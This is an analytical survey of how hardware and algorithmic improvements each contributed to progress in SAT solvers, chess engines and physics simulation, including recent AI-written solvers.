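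Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. If x occurs only in "x, or a" and "not x, or b", the solver can replace both clauses with "a, or b", which removes x. Inprocessing repeats such steps during the search, when learned clauses may have made new simplifications possible. PrecoSAT, the winner of 2009, was the first to do this. Developers have found it hard to decide when and for how long a solver should stop searching to simplify.

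### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte and colleagues used 200 formulas, which other researchers had sampled from competitions up to 2012 so that most were of medium difficulty. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one a Xeon from 2019 that ran at 3.0 GHz. Each run could take up to 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory, since Intel machines of about 2002 rarely had more. The table gives the number of formulas that each solver finished:

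| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Old solvers, average** | 53 | 80 |
| **Old solvers, virtual best** | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **New solvers, average** | 94 | 191 |
| **New solvers, virtual best** | 124 | 198 |

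New solvers on the old machine solved 94 instances on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers also did better in eight of the nine pairings (the paper gives seven, which does not match its own counts). The virtual best solvers tied at 124 instances. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The new machine alone adds 27 formulas to the average of 53, and the new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138. So 70 of the 138, just over half, are gained only when both change. One way to divide the whole gain is to average each change's contribution over the two possible orders. The new machine adds 27 formulas if it comes first and 97 if it comes second, an average of 62. The new solvers add 41 or 111, an average of 76. Hardware therefore gets 45% of the gain and software 55%. For the virtual best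 solvers, the same calculation gives exactly 50% each.

These percentages are based on counts of solved formulas, so they are not log shares and cannot be compared with those for LP and MIP. The count also cannot exceed 200, and the new solvers on the new machine were already close to that, so even a large further speed-up would barely have raised it.

Counts of solved formulas can also make two improvements look dependent on each other when they aren't. Suppose that an old solver on the old machine takes 100,000 seconds for each of 100 formulas, and that the new machine and the new solver are each 20 times faster. Either one alone cuts the time to 5,000 seconds, still over the limit of 900, while both together cut it to 250. The count stays at zero unless both are used, even though the two speed-ups just multiply. Some of the 70 formulas may be like this.

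Another part of the experiment gives better evidence of a real interaction between hardware and algorithms. Fichte and colleagues also ran several SAT solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His plain backtracking solver finished 6 formulas on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine, while his clause-learning solver finished 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The newer hardware didn't help plain backtracking, presumably because its search grows so quickly with the size of the formula. But when Knuth's preprocessor simplified the formulas first, backtracking finished 45 on the new machine.

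### Wrong answers from old solvers

In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues tested old solvers themselves and called the Time Leap Challenge "bogus". They objected that its set of formulas was small and unusual and, more seriously, that it counted wrong answers as solved. Both zChaff and Grasp reported one formula as satisfiable that the other solvers found unsatisfiable, and zChaff did so in 0.1 seconds without making any guesses. Fichte and colleagues had said in their paper that they did not check the solvers' answers.

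The critics describe a likely cause in their slides, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023). Several old solvers limit the length of a clause and silently truncate longer ones, so they solve a different formula. Others give wrong results on 64-bit systems. Grasp's counts look suspicious because it finished far more formulas than zChaff on the old machine, yet gained only three from a machine twenty years newer. In the museum's tests, a repaired Grasp solved 35 of the 300 formulas from the 2011 competition, while Chaff solved 103. Wrong answers that arrive almost instantly on any machine would explain both Grasp's lead over zChaff and its small gain from the newer machine, though only a check of every answer could confirm this.

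The errors probably have little effect on the overall result. Biere and colleagues found nine contradictions among the old solvers' runs on the new machine, not counting formulas that only zChaff claimed to have solved. If all nine answers were wrong, the average of 80 would fall to 77. If the same errors also occurred on the old machine, hardware's share of the gain would fall from 45% to 44%. The errors matter more for the tie between the virtual best solvers, since removing nine formulas would leave the old solvers with 115 against the new solvers' 124. Biere and colleagues write that this change is substantial and favours the new solvers, and that Fichte and colleagues promised to deal with the errors in an extended version.

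### Why the 2019 winner did badly on the old machine

MapleSat19 won the SAT Race of 2019 and finished the most formulas on the 2019 machine. On the 1999 machine it finished 77, compared with 106 for Glucose and 84 for MiniSat from 2008. Similarly, the 2013 version of Lingeling finished 87 formulas on the old machine and the 2019 version only 70. On the new machine the two were much closer, at 186 and 179.

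Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They suspect that the solver's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning to modern hardware contribute. Inprocessing is unlikely to be the full explanation, because CaDiCaL also uses it and still finished 98.

Modern processors can carry out many instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from memory, so a solver can do elaborate reasoning about each clause without slowing down much. The same reasoning may have taken up a much larger share of the run on a Pentium III. The time limit could matter too. By clock speed alone, 900 seconds on the old machine correspond to 140 seconds on the new one, whereas competitions allow 5,000 seconds and developers tune their solvers for that limit. The 2016 winner, an ancestor of MapleSat19, changed its rule for choosing variables only after 2,500 seconds. MapleSat19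 no longer used this timed switch, so the switch cannot be the cause, but it shows how closely a solver's design can follow competition conditions.

Whether SAT solvers improved between 2016 and 2019 depends on the machine. MapleSat19 solves seven more formulas than Glucose on the 2019 machine but 29 fewer on the 1999 machine. Measuring algorithmic progress only on new hardware would credit the algorithm with all of the gain from adapting solvers to that hardware.

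### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues collected as many past competition winners as they could find, along with some other historic solvers, and ran them all on one type of machine from 2016. They allowed 5,000 seconds and 127 gigabytes of memory. Much of the work went into repairs, which came to almost 10,000 lines of patches, and in the end no two solvers contradicted each other on any of the six sets of formulas. The counts for two of these sets, from their slides, show how the field advanced:

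| Solver | What was new | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm (1992) | backtracking only | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997) | clause learning | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | watched literals | 103 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | preprocessing | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | preprocessing in the same program | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2011) | better clause deletion | 212 | 191 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | separate modes for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | 217 | 237 |
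| Kissat (2020) | local search, more aggressive inprocessing | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | random walks | 249 | 281 |

Clause learning did not reliably help until Chaff made it fast. Grasp beat the 1992 backtracking solver on the 2011 set but lost to it on the 2022 set. On the 2021 set, the 1992 solver finished 57 formulas, including three that none of the other 31 solvers finished, while Chaff finished 51 and Grasp 18.

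Biere and colleagues wanted to answer fellow researchers who had claimed that there was "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. Their counts contradict this, showing little improvement in most years but a jump every three to five years. One jump came with preprocessing around 2005 and 2006. Another came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the set of formulas.

How much progress appears also depends on the formulas tested. Laurent Simon had suggested that the way recent competitions choose formulas favours recent solvers. Biere and colleagues reply that the 2011 set shows the same progress, but the gain on that set was about half as large. From Glucose in 2011 to the winner of 2022, the share of solved formulas rose by 12 percentage points on the 2011 set and by 23 on the 2022 set. The winners of 2019 to 2022 each solved 80 of the 100 formulas from 2002.

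Developers also tune each solver on formulas from earlier competitions. The 2022 winner, which was built from the 2021 winner, solved six more formulas than its predecessor on the 2021 set, which its developers could study beforehand, but three fewer on the 2022 set, which they had not seen. These differences are too small to show much about progress in a single year, but tuning cannot explain the rise from 47 to 281 solved formulas since Chaff.

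Several of the museum's curators write solvers or organise competitions, and they acknowledge an interest in showing progress. They also cite less favourable tests. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used competition winners from 2016 to 2020 in programs that call a SAT solver repeatedly, and saw no improvement over MiniSat on most problems of one type. In a later test that also used repeated calls, but for a different task, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

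### Slower gains in the competition records

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that solvers in the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011 improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of formula. If these are gains in speed, solvers would take 5 to 14 years to become twice as fast. Grace noted that retrospective tests showed much faster progress.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of formulas. Organisers want each competition to challenge current solvers, so they have little use for formulas that every solver now solves in a second. They may therefore drop a formula just when a new idea has made it easy. Retrospective tests on recent formulas, by contrast, favour new solvers, as the MIPLIB 2017 models did.

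The time limit also caps the gains in competition averages, as it did in the MIP tests. In the museum's counts, each newly solved formula adds one to the total, no matter how long an older solver would have needed to solve it. RSat, from 2007, solved 166 formulas of the 2011 set, and Glucose, from 2011, solved 212. Nobody knows how many more hours RSat would have needed to solve as many as Glucose.

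Grace's four years also fell in a period of slower progress, after preprocessing arrived and before the improvements of 2016 to 2020. Her percentages are a fair measure of how much solvers typically improved from one competition to the next, but they would be a poor guide to twenty years of SAT solving. The museum covers the longer period but gives no speed-up factor, and it gives no hardware factor either because all its runs used one type of machine.

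### Competitions since 2024

A new version of Kissat took first place in all three categories of the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. In 2025, Kissat came second to AE-Kissat-MAB. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 formulas and Kissat solved 321. The winner solved ten more satisfiable formulas than Kissat but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

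A combination of Kissat and Satsuma, which detects symmetries in a formula as some MIP solvers do in a model, won the main track in 2026. It solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that took part. Counts from different years don't show whether solvers got better or worse, because the formulas and the machines change from year to year.

The same report gives a rough idea of how much extra hardware helps. The group's parallel solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. If the tracks used the same formulas, as the group's comparison implies, allowing 6.4 times as much core time as in the main track added 24 formulas. Another fivefold increase added only one, although the time limit was a fifth as long. The main-track winner was a different program,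 so the gain of 24 reflects software as well as hardware.

### Solvers that language models improve or write

SAT is convenient for testing code from language models because other programs can check a solver's answers. If the solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, a checker substitutes the solver's values into the clauses. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, it has to supply a proof. In 2025 the organisers gave proof checkers up to 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's limit. A wrong assignment disqualified the solver.

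AE-Kissat-MAB's victory under these rules is the best-confirmed success of this kind. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, by its developers Ding, Luo and colleagues, describes a system that combines evolutionary search with advice from language models, including DeepSeek-R1. However, the models were improving a solver that people had already written, and the competition result cannot show how much of the gain came from the models.

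In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language models more freedom. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. Over 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes, another wrote the code, and 800 computing nodes tested the results on the 2024 formulas. The system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, 4 that failed correctness checks and 9 that had become much slower.

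On the 2025 formulas, which were not used in this process, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 in the same tests, slightly more than in the competition because the machines were different. The lead of 13 formulas comes from the developers' own runs, and SATLUTION does not appear in the official results for 2025. Yu and colleagues also present this lead as a victory over "human-designed" winners, which does not fit Ding and colleagues' account of how they made AE-Kissat-MAB.

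An earlier system, AutoSAT, let language models rewrite only certain decision rules inside a solver. Yiwen Sun and colleagues report that it beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

Green and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The model worked with 80% of the formulas in each family, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. Each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. The new solvers were on average 12 times faster than the best of four past competition winners on each family, or 5 times faster if the time for checking answers is included. In 14% of the families, they were at least 100 times faster, again including checking.

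Many of these programs do not use clause learning. One recognises formulas that encode placing more non-attacking rooks on a chessboard than it has rows, and refutes them by counting. Such a program is very useful, but only to someone who has to solve thousands of similar formulas, so the factor of 5 is not comparable with progress in general-purpose solvers.

Green and colleagues add that a general solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won "the SAT track" in 2026. This may mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas or a separate contest for AI-written solvers. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* set up such contests in 2026 and excluded AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers from the regular prizes. SAtRes lists Satsuma combined with Kissat as the main track winner.

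*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a similar case in a neighbouring field, where a language-model agent wrote a solver for formulas that combine logic with linear inequalities. In its developers' own tests, the solver solved more problems than OpenSMT, the winner of the matching 2026 competition track. The work took a month and about a thousand recorded code changes. The agent usually began with a naive version of each method and needed considerable human supervision to make it fast.

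## Chess engines

Unlike a SAT solver, which may run out of time without an answer, a chess engine always has a move to play. Better hardware or software improves its moves rather than shortening its running time. To compare hardware and software gains, researchers have to measure playing strength and then work out how much extra speed would have produced the same improvement.

### Search and evaluation

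An engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each. A hand-written evaluation function might count a queen as nine pawns and subtract something for an exposed king. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always chooses its best move.

The number of positions grows very quickly with depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, which has 10,000 lines after four turns and a million after six. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves.

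Engines skip most of these lines by alpha-beta pruning. Suppose an engine has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that it would lose its queen to one of the replies to a second move. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies. If the engine always tries the best moves first, the work grows as if each position had about six moves, the square root of 35. This fits Levy and Newborn's estimate that an engine must run six times as fast to search one level deeper.

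### What an Elo point is worth

The Elo system rates players so that the difference d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. An engine can score 64% without winning 64% of its games, for example with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games.

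Doubling an engine's speed adds a roughly fixed number of rating points because each extra level of search multiplies the work by about the same factor. If searching one level deeper takes six times the speed and adds 200 points, doubling the speed adds about 77. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

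The gain from extra speed shrinks as engines get faster. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a repost of test data for Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, shows that a 16% speed-up added 32 points in games with a basic allowance of ten seconds per side, but only 21 in games with sixty seconds. As searches get deeper, searching further changes the chosen move less often, and good players can draw even against stronger opponents. One participant in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* argues that above a certain quality of play, an engine may be able to draw however much better its opponent is.

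### Converting points into speed

If doubling the speed adds p rating points, an improvement of g points is worth g/p doublings, or a hardware speed-up of 2^(g/p). *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives figures for Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 13 is rated 379 points higher on CCRL, a rating list that gives engines equivalent computing time. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from an eightfold increase in computing, or 63 per doubling. The newer software was therefore worth 379/63, or about six doublings, which is a factor of about 64.

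This conversion is very sensitive to the rating gap. The gap was 631 points in Stockfish's own matches between versions, which would give ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000, but such matches tend to exaggerate rating differences.

Hippke also measured the factor directly, by giving Stockfish 3 more time until it played as well as Stockfish 13. This took 32 times as much computing, with a stated range of 30 to 35. The real uncertainty is probably larger. Each doubling of computing normally gains fewer points than the one before, but if the first three doublings closed half of the 379-point gap, the last two must have closed the other half. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

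To estimate the hardware gain, he compared good desktop processors costing less than $1,000 in 2013 and 2021. Search speed rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second, about an eightfold gain. Algorithms contributed a factor of 32, so they account for 63% of the combined speed-up on a log scale.

Hardware's share of the progress is 23% to 33%, rather than the 30% to 50% that Hippke credits to computing. He divides the 189 points gained from hardware by 631 and by 379, which are the gaps between old and new software at equal speed. Those gaps contain no hardware gain, so the 189 points have to be added to them to get the total progress. That makes hardware's share 23% of 820 points or 33% of 568.

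### Fifty points a year

In a 2013 survey, Grace found that chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She considered her estimates of how much hardware contributed to this progress very noisy but consistent with a share of about half.

Grace's evidence includes games that Ken Thompson ran in the 1970s between versions of his engine Belle searching to different depths. Each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. In 2008 SSDF, a Swedish rating list, moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Grace subtracted estimates for the cores and the operating system and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubling of speed, compared with the 60 points that chess forums used as a rule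 of thumb.

If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, as in Bixby's LP record, these estimates imply very different shares:

| Evidence | Points per doubling | Hardware's share of 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, below 2,000 points | about 77 | about 100% |
| Forum rule of thumb | 60 | 80% |
| SSDF's change of machines | 0 to 30 | 0% to 40% |

An even split between hardware and software is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence rules out almost no other split. Levy and Newborn argued for 200 rating points per level of search depth by attributing all the progress of the best programs from 1978 to 1989 to deeper search on faster machines. Grace objects that this would imply almost no software progress in those years.

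Tests on equal hardware show that software did improve later. Komodo, the top engine on CCRL in 2013, was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. But nearly all of that gain came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared, so the average is a poor guide to the usual pace. SSDF introduced the same version along with its new machines, which makes the jump on its list even harder to divide between hardware and software.

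In Go, Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap, roughly one amateur rank. The programs in her hardware tests chose moves by simulating many games to the end. Each doubling of the number of simulations added around 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program with half the computing, though the gain shrank as the number grew. Grace again judged this consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress. But the Elo gains were measured in games between programs, while many of the gains in stones were measured in games against people, so the two scales may not match.

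Software also mattered a good deal in Go. MoGo, a strong program from 2008, needed only 64 simulations per move to play as well as FatMan did with 1,024.

### Old engines on new machines

A chess engine's design may suit the machines of its day, as MapleSat19's apparently did in SAT. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring this by finding how much computing a new engine needs to match an old one running on an old machine, and how much an old engine needs to match a new one running on a new machine.

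Suppose the new engine can match the old one with a hundredth of the old machine's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's computing power to match the new one. The software is then 100 times better at the old task, and its fit to bigger computers adds another factor of 100. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment because he wanted to use the answer to forecast how fast software improves when research effort grows. Other forecasters have also used Stockfish's history for this purpose.

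In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8 would play on older computers by limiting the number of positions it could search. Hippke used old benchmark results to match each limit to a machine. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994, Stockfish had a rating of about 2,850, Kasparov's level. Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

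The gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the time was at most two to three orders of magnitude in computing, or a little over ten years of hardware progress. It was smaller on slower machines, such as the 386 PCs of the late 1980s. So the gain from better algorithms depends on the machine, as Christiano suspected. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

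The experiment probably overstates the new engine's strength on old hardware, because Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory throughout. Hippke concedes in a comment that this was almost unheard of on a 486. He also did not run anything on a real 486, where code written for modern processors might have lost more speed than the benchmarks indicate.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network, performed worse than Stockfish 8 on slow hardware. Hippke estimates that Leela would reach 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 would need only half as much computing for the same score. Leela's design gains more from fast machines, especially graphics processors.

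Testing old engines on new machines was harder. Hippke ran Rebel 6, from a family of engines that was among the strongest of the 1990s, on a modern computer for 1,000 games against Stockfish, and it lost them all. The Elo formula assigns an infinite difference to a score of zero, so the result shows only that the gap is very large. He used Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 instead, which are only eight years apart. Because his two successful tests used different engines, their factors can't be compared to find how much of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers.

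### Thompson, Ge and Manso's regressions

Thompson and colleagues did not run any old engines. They collected historical records from five fields and fitted straight lines to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Effect of ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
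| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | temperature error 0.30 to 0.36°F smaller | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | drilling success 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

They conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement, including "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their estimate therefore credits hardware with everything Christiano called adaptation, which he counted as software.

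The regressions cannot separate the effect of hardware from that of algorithms that improved over the same years, because computing power is their only explanatory variable. In chess, computing power grew tenfold about every seven years, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. That is about 270 points per tenfold increase, close to the regression's 242, so the fitted line mostly reflects the two trends. If hardware had caused only 10 of the 37.6 points and algorithms the rest, the line would be the same and would still "explain" 88% of the variation.

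For chess, Thompson and colleagues also measure computing power in positions per second. On the same machine, more efficient code raises that number and a more elaborate evaluation of each position lowers it.

The paper supports its causal interpretation with experiments by engineers, such as weather forecasters who let a model run for longer than usual, and with the large sums organisations spend on computers. Both are good evidence that more computing power helps, but not that it helps by as much as the fitted line implies.

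A stricter test in the paper's supplement compares changes in performance with changes in computing power from one data point to the next. In chess, the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power falls from 242 to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and the variation explained falls to 3%. At 93 points, computing power would account for about 35% of the yearly gain. This test probably errs in the opposite direction, understating the effect, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine and the data are noisy. In Go, the effect barely changes, at 209 points, but the variation explained drops by half. In weather prediction, only the three-day forecasts still show a significant effect.

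The figure of 6.7 points for protein folding comes from five programs, including both versions of AlphaFold, that differ in far more than computing power. As another check, the supplement reports tests in which the Rosetta@home project gave the same software more computing. For the hardest proteins, the kind used in the main regression, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 according to the table, or 3% according to the text. Either effect is much smaller than 6.7 points, though an old program may use extra computing less well than one designed for it.

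The other two fields, weather forecasting and oil exploration, have their own complications. Forecasters also gained satellites and other instruments over these decades. For oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues removed a time trend, which helps, but they had usable data for only one of the four companies they had planned to study.

### Small neural networks since 2020

When the 19th Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) began in August 2020, it was unclear whether Stockfish would adopt a small neural network called NNUE. Haworth and Hernandez, in *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship*, called this a radical change to the design of TCEC's most successful champion. Stockfish adopted NNUE and beat Leela 54½ to 45½ in the final, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *TCEC Season 19*.

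The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the engine can update most of the first layer from the previous position instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, so Stockfish could keep its deep search. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether.

The network has also made older aids less useful. Endgame tables, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces, added 15.8 points for version 8 of Stockfish but only 2.7 for version 15, according to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results.

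In a test of old and new engines on the same machine, all the gain from NNUE would count as algorithmic, although much of it depends on computing done beforehand. Stockfish 18's developers trained its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela's network. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge from his experiment, or at least measure its effect, if producing it took more computing than the old engine's developers could have obtained. A commenter on his post gives an extreme example from Go, where KataGo, running on one processor core with a single simulation per move, reaches a rank that older programs could not reach even on large clusters.

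In its developers' tests, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released that September, gained up to 44 more. Version 17 appeared in September 2024, so the engine gained around 45 points a year, close to Grace's long-run average, and none of the gain came from faster machines. These are the best results from matches between versions, so they probably overstate the gain against other engines.

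Reckless, a new competitor to Stockfish, first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024, according to Chessdom's *Chess News*. It reached the final that ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the final with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses.

Elo points are becoming a less useful measure of progress in chess engines. Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, expected in a 2021 forum discussion that extra processor threads would add fewer points with NNUE, because engines already played so well on one thread. A 46-point improvement is equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase in speed if doubling the speed adds 63 points, but to a 2.9-fold increase if doubling adds 30.

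A direct comparison of computing time avoids this problem. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14, released in 2021, at roughly the same quality. If so, the software's speed doubled about every 15 months. Hippke's factor of 32 over the previous eight years implies a doubling every 19 months.

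## Factoring integers and simulating physical systems

Hippke found that a modern chess engine's advantage shrinks on very slow machines. Formulas for the number of operations in physics simulation and factoring show a similar effect, because a better method's advantage grows with the size of the problem. The choice of problem size therefore affects how much of the credit goes to hardware and how much to algorithms.

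### Poisson's equation on a grid

Poisson's equation gives the electric potential that a distribution of charge produces. To solve it in a cube, a program computes the potential at every point of a grid with n points on each side. The potential at each point equals the average of the potentials at its six neighbours plus a term for the local charge, which gives n³ equations in n³ unknowns.

Banded elimination removes the unknowns one after another, as in school algebra. If the program numbers the points layer by layer, a point's neighbours are at most n² places away in the list. Removing one unknown therefore changes about n² equations, each with about n² coefficients, which takes about n⁴ operations. Removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷ operations.

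Relaxation starts from a guess and repeatedly moves each value towards the value its neighbours imply. Suppose each sweep moves every value halfway there. If the errors along a line of points alternate between 1 and −1, one sweep removes them all. But if the error is a single smooth hump across 64 points, each sweep shrinks it by only 0.06%, and halving it takes about 1,150 sweeps. On a line of 8 points, halving the same hump takes about 18 sweeps.

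Multigrid methods exploit this difference. They remove the jagged errors on the fine grid, pass the smooth remainder to a grid with half as many points per side, and repeat the process on ever coarser grids. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add only a seventh to the work. Full multigrid starts on the coarsest grid and uses each answer as the first guess for the next finer one. It needs about n³ operations, fewer than banded elimination by a factor of n⁴.

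With 64 points a side, the gain is 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2003 report to the US Department of Energy, used this grid to argue that algorithms had sped up the calculation about as much as Moore's law had over the same four decades. David Keyes, the report's editor, counts 24 hardware doublings of 18 months each in his 2012 slides, *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD*. These doublings take 36 years and also give a speed-up of about 16.8 million. He traces the comparison to a 1992 US government report.

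The two factors match exactly because 64 is 2⁶, so 64⁴ is 2²⁴. Another grid would have given another result:

| Points a side | Gain from multigrid | Gain from hardware | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 33% |
| 64 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 50% |
| 512 | 69 billion | 16.8 million | 60% |

In general, the algorithms' share is log₂ n / (log₂ n + 6). Keyes notes on the same slide that the algorithmic factor grows with problem size, and the 2003 report also mentions this.

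### What the calculation leaves out

These operation counts ignore constant factors. If full multigrid needed 50 operations per point and banded elimination needed exactly n⁷ operations in total, the gain would be about 340,000 with 64 points a side and 82 with 8. The algorithms' share of the speed-up would fall to 43% and 21%, respectively.

Old machines could not have run banded elimination at this size, because it has to store about n⁵ numbers, which at 64 points a side is more than a billion, or 8.6 gigabytes. Multiplying the hardware and algorithm speed-ups implies that a calculation that now takes one second would once have taken nine million years. Like the 82 years for Bixby's production-planning model, that figure is calculated rather than measured.

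The starting date matters as well. These are the usual milestones, with their approximate operation counts:

| Year | Method | Operations | At 64 points a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | Over-relaxation, which overshoots each correction | n⁴ log n | 70 million |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients, which avoids undoing earlier progress | n³·⁵ log n | 8.7 million |
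| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 262,000 |

On a log scale, two-thirds of the algorithmic gain came in the first three years. From 1950 to 1984, the operation count fell by a factor of only about 270, while hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become nearly seven million times faster. A comparison that started in 1950 would therefore attribute about a quarter of the speed-up to algorithms instead of half. Even the first jump was partly due to a poor choice of starting point, because Keyes also lists Gauss–Seidel relaxation, a nineteenth-century method that needs about 1,000 times fewer operations than banded elimination on this grid.

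Further progress of this kind is impossible for Poisson's equation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004) explains that a solver needs at least about n³ operations, because just printing the answer takes that many. If hardware doubled another 24 times, the algorithms' share at 64 points a side would fall from 50% to 33%.

### Measuring the gain in grid size

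Scientists often use a faster solver to run a finer grid rather than to finish sooner. Suppose an old machine with banded elimination can handle 8 points a side overnight. Ignoring constant factors and memory limits, these are the largest grids that each combination could handle in the same time:

| | Old machine | Machine 16.8 million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | 8 | 86 |
| Full multigrid | 128 | 32,768 |

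The faster machine alone makes the grid 11 times finer, because doubling the number of points per side multiplies the cost of elimination by 128. Multigrid alone makes it 16 times finer. Together they make it 4,096 times finer, far more than 11 × 16, because a method whose cost grows slowly gains much more from a faster machine. On a log scale, hardware alone accounts for 29% of the gain, the algorithm alone for 33% and the interaction between them for 38%, although for any fixed grid the two speed-ups multiply.

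### Whole simulations

Solving Poisson's equation is usually only one part of a simulation. If the solver takes up 90% of the running time, making it 16.8 million times faster speeds up the whole program only tenfold. But according to the U.S. Department of Energy report, if the solver's work grows faster than the grid, its share of the running time eventually rises to 90%, then 99%, then 99.9%. At 99.9%, the same improvement would make the program 1,000 times faster. The report also warns that fast solvers such as multigrid are more fragile than general-purpose ones and may not work at all on equations without the right structure.

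Other gains come from changing what the program simulates. Suppose a climate model has to take tiny time steps only because sound waves cross its grid quickly. An implicit method, which solves a system of equations at each step, might need 100 times as much computation per step but allow steps 10,000 times as long, making the simulation 100 times faster overall. The model then no longer tracks the sound waves, and a specialist has to judge whether they matter. Counting the whole factor of 100 as a faster way to do the same calculation would overstate the improvement.

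The best-known chart of such gains shows the "effective speed" of programs that simulate magnetic fusion, in which a magnetic field confines a very hot gas. Effective speed presumably means the speed a machine would need for the old methods to keep up with the new ones. The chart appears in Jardin's *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (2003) and again in the Department of Energy's second volume. Grace reads it as showing that software contributed about as much as hardware, but notes that it comes with little explanation.

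Jardin's chart was part of an argument for funding 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for plasma science. He reports that large plasma codes ran at only 2% to 10% of their machines' peak speed, mainly because memory could not supply data fast enough. If the chart's hardware line follows peak speeds, it may overstate how much the simulations gained from new machines.

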